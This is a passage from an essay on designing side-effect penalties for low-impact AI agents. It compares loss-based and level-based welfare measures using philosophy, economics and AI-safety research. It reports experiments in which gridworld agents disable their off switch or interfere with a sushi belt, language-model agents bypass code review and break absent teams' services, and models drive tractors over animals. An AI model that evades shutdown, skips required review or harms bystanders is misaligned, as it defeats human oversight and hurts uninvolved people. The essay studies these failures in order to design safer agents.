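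Scanlon also defends a principle of established practices. Under this principle, it is wrong to violate a widely accepted practice if people need some such practice to avoid a result that everyone has strong reason not to want, and if the practice is not unfair or unnecessarily burdensome. The last condition limits how much protection a baseline should give. An agent may have to respect Ana's hold on a ramp under ordinary rules, but the principle does not protect holdings that depend on a seriously unjust practice. An agent acting for a body with authority to redistribute, such as a tax office carrying out a law, is also in a different position.

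### An experiment on other people's reference points

In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people with nothing to gain themselves protect others from losses. Participants read that a coin flip had given one stranger $5 and another $15, and could transfer any whole-dollar amount between the two. The recipients already knew their initial amounts in the treatment condition, but in the control condition they did not and would learn only the final ones. The recipients would never find out that somebody else had decided the transfer.

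Among the 2,194 participants who remained after excluding people who finished implausibly fast, the control group moved an average of $4.37 of the $5 needed for equality. The treatment group moved $0.79 less, or 18 percent. Most of the difference came from people who transferred nothing. They made up about 12 percent of the control group and 25 percent of the treatment group. The most common choice in both groups was still an equal split of $10 each.

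Another session varied whether luck or performance on test questions had determined the initial amounts. Telling participants that the recipients had earned their initial amounts reduced transfers by $1.81. Knowing the initial amounts had a little under half that effect.

The main result was similar when the same participants answered both versions. Most choices were hypothetical, but the effect also appeared in a session where each decision had a 10 percent chance of being carried out. The effect was weaker and less certain when participants read that recipients had been warned their amounts might change. This makes it less likely that participants were just keeping an implied promise.

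An earlier version of the paper, *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko, 2015), attributed the effect to participants who took risks to avoid losses themselves. The 2022 version did not find a stronger effect among more loss-averse people, though it reports that its measures of loss aversion agreed poorly with one another.

The experiment gives only limited support to a loss-based penalty. The control group equalized almost completely, so participants seem to have cared little about initial holdings that nobody knew about. They were mostly protecting people from disappointment. A designer could include disappointment in the measure of welfare and keep a rule based on levels. Charité and colleagues show that a standard utilitarian sum can justify leaving inequality in place if people's utility drops sharply when they lose. Also, if participants were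 smoothly weighing one person's low level against another's loss, we would expect more of them to choose an amount between nothing and full equality, but hardly anyone did.

The fact that people respect reference points does not show that they should, because protecting what people are used to can preserve an injustice. Charité and colleagues cite Gunnar Myrdal's study of American race relations in the 1940s, in which white Southerners argued that Black people suffered less from poverty because they were used to having little.

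### Deriving a weighted loss

A penalty can combine loss and level by multiplying each loss by a weight that depends on the person's baseline. Calculus shows where such weights could come from. Let g be an increasing, concave function that turns a welfare level into moral value. A person who falls from b to w loses g(b) − g(w). If the loss is small, g is nearly a straight line between the two levels, with slope g′(b), so

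g(b) − g(w) ≈ g′(b) · (b − w)

Each person's weight is the slope of g at their baseline. Because g is concave, people who have less get a larger weight. With the logarithm, g′(b) = 1/b, so the weights are 0.01 for Ana, 0.02 for Ben and 0.05 for Cal. Each weighted loss is then the person's proportional loss, and the rule adds these up instead of using only the largest.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
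|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the slope at the baseline | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Exact fall in the sum of logarithms, as for the Nash product | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Weighted by the slope at the final level | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

B ranks first in every row, but the approximation makes A and C tie, while A is clearly worse by the exact figures. The error is largest for A because Ana loses 40 percent of her baseline, and each point she loses matters more than the last. If the agent took the 40 points from Ana one at a time and updated her weight after each, the total would be about 0.51.

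When g is strictly concave, the slope at the baseline understates a loss and the slope at the final level overstates it. Voorhoeve's description of claims is closer to the final-level version, since he measures a claim from the level the person would be at without help.

The error can also change which action ranks first. With g(w) = −1/w, the baseline weights give 0.0040 for A and 0.0048 for B, so the agent would take 40 points from Ana. The exact figures are 0.0067 and 0.0063, which favour B. A designer can avoid this by using the exact difference and clipping it:

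penalty = Σ max(0, g(b) − g(w))

Clipping keeps the rule from depending only on welfare levels, the problem Voorhoeve describes. Suppose action F takes 30 points from Ana to give Cal 2. With g(w) = −1/w, the unclipped rule ranks F slightly above doing nothing. The clipped penalty is 0.0043 for F and zero for doing nothing, so the agent does not choose F.

The weights depend on levels, so comparing weighted losses across bystanders requires a common zero as well as a common unit. The designer must also choose g. Scanlon doubts that reasons have a strength we can measure apart from judgements about which reason is sufficient in a particular conflict. On that view, a formula for g can only summarize such judgements.

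### Distributional weights in government

Some governments have used weights of this kind in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the monetary gains and losses from a policy. A distributional weight makes a pound or dollar count for more if it goes to, or comes from, somebody with a low income. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η describes how quickly an extra unit of money becomes less valuable as income rises. With η = 0, an extra unit is worth the same to everyone, and η = 1 gives logarithmic utility.

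The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses 1.3 for η. A November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US federal guidance on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use weights and suggested a value of 1.4. An executive order of January 2025 directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke that revision and bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies are to describe distributional effects separately.

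If we again treat the bystanders' numbers as incomes and use Ben's 50 as the reference, the weighted losses are as follows.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights (η = 0) | 40 | 12 | 15 |
| Logarithm (η = 1) | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Green Book value (η = 1.3) | 16.2 | 12 | 23.5 |
| 2023 Circular A-4 value (η = 1.4) | 15.2 | 12 | 24.9 |

At either official value, a dollar lost by Cal counts more than eight times as much as one lost by Ana, which is enough to move C from second place to last.

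Cost-benefit analysts apply the same weights to gains as to losses, whereas a side-effect penalty may leave gains out. Under the Green Book value of η, Ana's loss of 30 in action F counts as about 12 and Cal's gain of 2 as about 7, so the analyst would still reject F. Above an η of about 1.7, Cal's gain would outweigh Ana's loss and the analyst would accept F.

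## Which input suits a low-impact agent

Researchers who work on low-impact agents want one that does its task, leaves the rest of the world much as it was, and stays safe even if its designer has misjudged what matters. All three aims are relevant to the choice between losses and levels.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give such an agent the utility function

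U = u − μR

Here u rewards the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. R compares the world in which the AI is running with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but not on R, so a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task. A very powerful AI designed to make paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone. They concede that people really want low negative impact, but they penalize impact in general because nobody can define the negative kinds in advance.

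In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why they would penalize irreversible changes rather than ban them. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban would rule out the omelette, however high the reward for it. A penalty of the right size outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

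The third aim, safety under a mistaken objective, is central to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designer can correct the objective later. Correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected objective needs, so the method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that agents trained this way were careful and still effective even when the other goals were randomly generated.

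That result suggests why a comparison with a baseline can work even with bad value functions. Suppose a designer draws Ana's value function V at random. An agent that tries to raise V will pursue arbitrary changes. If the agent is instead penalized for departures from the inaction baseline, a wrong V does not by itself give it a reason to act. When it does nothing, the actual state is the baseline state, so Ana's loss is V(s) − V(s) = 0, however wrong V is. A wrong V can still mislead the agent once it starts on a task, since the penalty may miss a real loss.

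### Five tests

We can turn these aims into tests of the penalty term, ignoring task reward. Each test uses a case in which Ana, Ben and Cal start at their usual baselines of 100, 50 and 20.

- Inaction: no action scores better than doing nothing. In the test case, the agent could give Cal 5 points at nobody's expense.
- Transfer: moving welfare between bystanders, unasked, earns nothing. The agent moves 10 points from Ana to Cal, leaving them at 90 and 30.
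- Swap: the score gets worse if two people exchange fortunes. Ana falls to 20 and Cal rises to 100.
- Size: a large loss scores worse than a small one even if everyone else is unharmed. The agent takes either 40 points or 4 from Ana.
- Hardship: a loss counts for more if it falls on someone less able to bear it. The agent takes 5 points from either Cal or Ana.

The inaction, transfer and swap tests define what it means to leave people's lives as they were. The size test comes from a fault that Krakovna and colleagues found in an older penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. In one of their gridworlds, an agent with this penalty pushed a box into a corner permanently because moving the box in any direction incurred the same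 penalty. The hardship test comes from the moral arguments about complaints rather than from impact measures, which mostly track the state of the world or the agent's own abilities.

In the table, the weighted clipped loss divides each person's clipped loss by that person's baseline and adds up the results. Higher scores are better for the rules that aggregate levels, and lower scores are better for the rules that aggregate losses.

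| | Inaction | Transfer | Swap | Size | Hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | Fails: the gift scores 175, inaction 170 | Passes: the total stays at 170 | Fails: the total stays at 170 | Passes: 130 for the large loss, 166 for the small | Fails: 165 either way |
| Maximin on levels | Fails: the gift lifts the minimum from 20 to 25 | Fails: the minimum rises from 20 to 30 | Fails: the minimum stays at 20 | Fails: 20 either way | Passes: 15 if Cal loses, 20 if Ana does |
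| Nash product of levels | Fails: the gift lifts the product from 100,000 to 125,000 | Fails: the product rises to 135,000 | Fails: the product stays at 100,000 | Passes: 60,000 for the large loss, 96,000 for the small | Passes: 75,000 if Cal loses, 95,000 if Ana does |
| Clipped sum | Passes: inaction scores 0, the best possible | Passes: costs 10 | Passes: costs 80 | Passes: 40 against 4 | Fails: 5 either way |
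| Minimax loss | Passes: inaction scores 0, the best possible | Passes: costs 10 | Passes: costs 80 | Passes: 40 against 4 | Fails: 5 either way |
| Weighted clipped loss | Passes: inaction scores 0, the best possible | Passes: costs 0.10 | Passes: costs 0.80 | Passes: 0.40 against 0.04 | Passes: 0.25 if Cal loses, 0.05 if Ana does |

Only the weighted clipped loss passes every test, but this is less impressive than it looks because the hardship test checks for exactly what the weights provide. The inaction and swap tests are more informative, since every rule based on losses passes them and every rule based on levels fails them.

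A designer could repair the inaction column by capping a levels rule at the score for doing nothing. Neither the gift to Cal nor the transfer would then earn anything. The swap would still go unpenalized because it leaves the list of levels unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in penalties on lost empowerment. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it may have as much control over its surroundings as before, so the penalty would not count the lost sushi.

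Some of the rules pass their tests only narrowly. The sum of levels passes the transfer test only because Cal gains exactly what Ana loses; if he gained 11 points when she lost 10, the total would rise to 171. Maximin protects Cal but treats a loss of 5 to Ben the same as a loss of 5 to Ana. Minimax loss ignores how many people lose, so if the hundred vases belonged to a hundred people, it would have the same flaw as the older penalty. It is therefore a weak choice as the only penalty, but it could still limit what any one person may lose.

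The winning rule needs little new machinery. Krakovna and colleagues write a whole family of penalties in the form

penalty = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(actual state))

where x runs over sources of value, wₓ is a weight, and f either keeps only decreases or takes the absolute change. If each x is a bystander, f clips, and the weight is larger for people with less, this is the weighted clipped loss. For large losses, the exact difference in a concave function of welfare is safer than a weight fixed at the baseline, and with the logarithm it passes the same five tests.

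### The baseline and the off switch

The inaction test assumes an inaction baseline. If the baseline is the initial state instead, an agent can score better by interfering with changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in a simulated restaurant where a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the initial-state baseline, agents under two of the three penalties took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, but they left it alone with either of the two inaction baselines.

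Clipping raises a different worry, on which the impact literature partly conflicts with the table. In another gridworld from the same paper, an agent could disable its off switch to reach its goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents disabled the switch if their penalty counted only decreases, but not if it counted changes in both directions. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so staying on increases what it can reach, and a clipped penalty ignores increases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a related reason for penalizing absolute change, which is that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

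Penalizing absolute changes in bystanders' welfare would penalize giving Cal 5 points as much as taking 5 from him. That seems a bad choice. The off-switch penalties measured the agent's own abilities, whereas a bystander penalty measures other people's welfare, which may not change when an agent disables its off-switch. A designer who worries about the switch probably needs a separate penalty on the agent's own power. That penalty can count increases in power without penalizing the agent for helping Cal.

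### What a loss penalty gives up

Suppose a robot could repair a village pump. Each of a thousand people would gain 100 points from the repair, and Ana would lose 1 point because of the noise. The clipped sum is 1 for the repair and 0 for doing nothing. It leaves out the 100,000 points of benefit, so a robot with no other reward leaves the pump broken. This is a serious objection because almost any worthwhile public project makes somebody worse off in some way.

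If the repair is the robot's task, the objection is much weaker, because the task reward can reflect the benefit and one point of noise will rarely outweigh it. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that designers usually know much more clearly what good they want than what harms they fear, which is a reason to specify the good in the task and leave the harms to a general penalty. The robot can also compensate Ana. Clipping applies to each person's overall change, so if the robot does something for her worth a point, her loss is zero.

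Neither reply covers benefits that nobody thought to ask for. A designer could give these less weight than losses by scoring an action as its total loss minus κ times its total gain. With κ = 0.01, the pump repair scores 1 − 1,000 = −999, so the robot carries it out. Action F, which takes 30 points from Ana to give Cal 2, still scores about 30. But this rule fails the inaction test, and it gives an agent that wildly overestimates the gains from some scheme a reason to hurt people to achieve them. How much of that risk to accept depends on how far the designer trusts the agent's estimates.

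Another objection is that a loss penalty preserves inequality. Ana has five times as much as Cal, perhaps for no good reason, and the penalty gives the agent no incentive to narrow the gap. As such agents take over more work, they might keep an unjust distribution in place.

With an inaction baseline, though, the agent has no reason to resist changes it didn't cause. If a new law moves 20 points from Ana to Cal, their baselines become 80 and 40. An agent that blocked the transfer would leave Cal 20 points below his baseline and be penalized for it. With the initial state as the baseline, the agent would have a reason to defend Ana's old position. The objection is harder to answer when agents replace people who used to help. Suppose a robot replaces a caretaker who brought Cal his shopping. If the baseline is a world in which the robot stands idle, the caretaker is already gone, so the penalty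 doesn't count Cal's loss of that help. To count it, the baseline has to be a world in which nobody deployed the robot and the caretaker still comes.

Weights help with a related danger. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many AIs could together have a large impact even if each one's impact is low. Suppose ten delivery robots, one after another, each take 2 points from Cal. Each robot's inaction baseline already includes the damage done by the robots before it. The clipped sum penalizes every robot by 2, even the last, which takes everything he has left. The weighted loss penalizes the first robot by 2/20 = 0.10, the second by 2/18 = 0.11, and the tenth by 2/2 = 1, while the penalty for taking 2 points from Ana would be only 0.02 for any of them. The rising weight makes the robots look for another route sooner, though it doesn't guarantee that they find one.

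Most people's first objection would probably be that the agent will not help. If Cal collapses in front of a delivery robot that did not cause his illness, and the robot drives past, his loss relative to inaction is zero. To make the robot help, a designer has to add something, such as a separate, limited reward for calling an ambulance. Armstrong and Levinstein devote much of their paper to exceptions of this kind. One exempts the content of an AI's messages from the penalty, which lets the AI give useful advice while blocking other routes to influence. They add that the advice may still be dangerous.

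The most inventive example in "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" has two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each AI's impact is measured only for the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI can give its coordinate and still count as low-impact. Since both are in fact switched on, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. This works for help planned in advance, but it doesn't cover unplanned emergencies, and I see no way to close that gap without giving the agent some reason to act on its own judgement of what is good for people.

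Lowering the penalty weight is also an unreliable fix. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that the next small reduction might take the AI straight from useless to dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead adjusts the weight while the agent is working, using statistical methods to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The value of that limit depends on how well the designer can recognize undesirable outcomes.

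### When the job is to improve welfare

Welfare levels are the natural input if the designer wants the agent to promote social welfare instead of keeping its impact low. In their 2024 restatement, Alamdari and colleagues propose that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to "maximizing the social welfare of the collective". An agent with that aim should repair the pump. Under the inaction test it would do better by staying idle, and the transfer test would rule out what may be its main work. If moving 10 points from Ana to Cal raises the Nash product, this agent has a reason to make the move. The designer would combine the welfare levels by whichever rule expresses their view of fairness.

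This aim demands more of the agent and the people who deploy it. Alamdari's group says that alignment in this sense does not require conforming to others' preferences or social norms, though doing so may often be useful. An agent with this discretion needs accurate value functions, because an overestimated gain to one person can now justify a real loss to another. It also needs the authority to redistribute, which a city's system for distributing donated food has but a passing courier robot lacks.

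A single agent can use both inputs. The food system could use absolute welfare levels to divide food among the people it serves, since its task is to improve their welfare, and they should not receive food in proportion to what they had last week. For the neighbours whose street its vans block, it could use a weighted clipped loss, so that the large benefits of the food do not obscure their losses in the total.

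### Options as well as outcomes

Preserving the ability to pursue other goals, as Turner and colleagues propose, becomes more important when several people have a stake in what one agent does. Suppose Ben and Cal share a garden robot. Ben wants a paved yard and Cal wants flowers. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum of their wishes and Ben's count for slightly more, it may pave everything. That could be the best compromise today, but it permanently rules out Cal's flowers, even if Ben moves away next year or the two of them reach a new agreement. A robot penalized for reducing what either of them could still achieve would favor putting down gravel or waiting for clearer instructions.

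The same point applies to bystanders, and value functions based on people's current habits can miss it. If Cal never visits the library, blocking the path to it leaves his value function unchanged, but if he takes up reading next month, he will have lost something he wants. The designer can allow for this by adding value functions for goals that Cal might adopt and clipping each one separately, so that gaining an option he doesn't need cannot offset losing one he does. But the more possible goals the designer includes, the more likely it is that a useful action will close off one of them.

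Alamdari et al. combine options with values in one formula. For each task that somebody might attempt, the formula multiplies the value of the final state by 1 if the person can start the task there and by 0 if they cannot. With a reward of −1 per step, a student who can cook dinner in seven steps contributes −7, while a student locked out of the kitchen contributes 0, so the agent would gain by locking the door. The designer has to shift the values so that being able to start a task always scores higher than being unable to.

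### Favours at an absent team's expense

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a harm penalty on language-model agents, which work through software tools and written messages. Two agents, Alice and Bob, share a code repository but have separate tasks. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob can edit. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding. Bob can then make the change for her without review, which the researchers call a favour. Other teams' services also depend on the shared files. Those teams are absent, so they are bystanders in the full sense.

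The penalty experiment used only tasks in which the obvious edit breaks an absent team's service and a more careful edit does not. For example, an owner might raise a limit for every service when adding a separate limit for Alice would be enough. Both agents ran on GPT-6-Luna, and each condition covered 20 runs of 10 tasks. Agents normally earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed. Under the penalty, everyone in the shared channel also lost 10 points for each absent team's test that failed.

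The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The favour rate fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent of tasks, and the rate at which requesters succeeded fell by the same amount. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer, but partly by reducing it. Converting their percentages into counts gives a more favourable picture:

| Out of 200 tasks | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
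|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback on failed tests | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback that identifies the cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, harmful favours halved and harmless ones rose by 20, so at least in this setting it did not produce an agent that refuses to help. In some cases, though, it did prevent harmless help. In one task, the owner originally made a safe edit that kept log files longer for a single service. Under the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal but didn't edit the file, and Alice kept asking a reviewer who never answered.

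The feedback conditions make it hard to attribute the penalty condition's effect to the penalty itself. In the feedback conditions, agents lost no points for harming others and only received a report on what the previous task had broken. They did more favours than agents under the penalty and caused about as much harm. Agents in the penalty condition also learned after each task how many of the absent teams' tests had failed, so this information may account for much of the effect. In a separate, smaller run on a mix of tasks, keeping a reviewer available throughout worked better than either approach had. The agents did no favours, and 93 percent of requesters succeeded.

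This experiment doesn't show whether losses or levels are the better input. The absent teams' tests pass before anyone edits the files, so those teams can lose but not gain, and a sum gives the same ranking with either input. The penalty counts failed tests regardless of whose they are, so it ignores swaps and transfers between teams and gives no extra weight to a struggling team. Every task also had a harmless solution, so the agents never had to choose whom to harm. Finally, the penalty was a rule in the agents' instructions, which may work differently from a reward term used in training.

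### What agents pay to avoid harm

A designer might hope that capable language models already care enough about bystanders to need no penalty. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuel nine models would spend to spare an animal. Each model drives two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over the animal, which uses no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually uses 2 units. The tractors carry enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything.

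The share of encounters in which a model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4 percent (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8 percent (GPT-4o mini). Rocks would have damaged the tractor, and all nine models steered around almost all of them, so they understood the controls. In these runs, the instructions listed morality, without defining it, among the things the crew would be scored on. Without that line, the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over between 85 and 100 percent of the animals they met. Even with the line included, adding four bullet points on how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39 percent.

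The models also did not act as though they put a stable weight on harm. An agent with one fixed weight for an animal's life would always go around until the extra fuel outweighed that life, then never do so. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose gradually, from 17 percent when going around took 1 unit of fuel to 39 percent when it took 8. Some of that gradual rise may reflect differences between species, since all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that farm animals' economic value is part of the reason. If so, the models' implicit weights partly follow an animal's value to its owner, which is very different from the hardship test.

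The moral instructions sharply reduced the killing in most of the reasoning models but had no significant effect on how much of the neighbouring farmer's corn the models took. The tractor stopped and prompted for a decision about each animal, but there was no such prompt about the corn. Brazilek and colleagues also tested two models with instructions that listed the treatment of animals as a scored criterion alongside morality. This removed nearly all the remaining killing, with the rate falling from 19 to 0.6 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 7.5 to 0.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.
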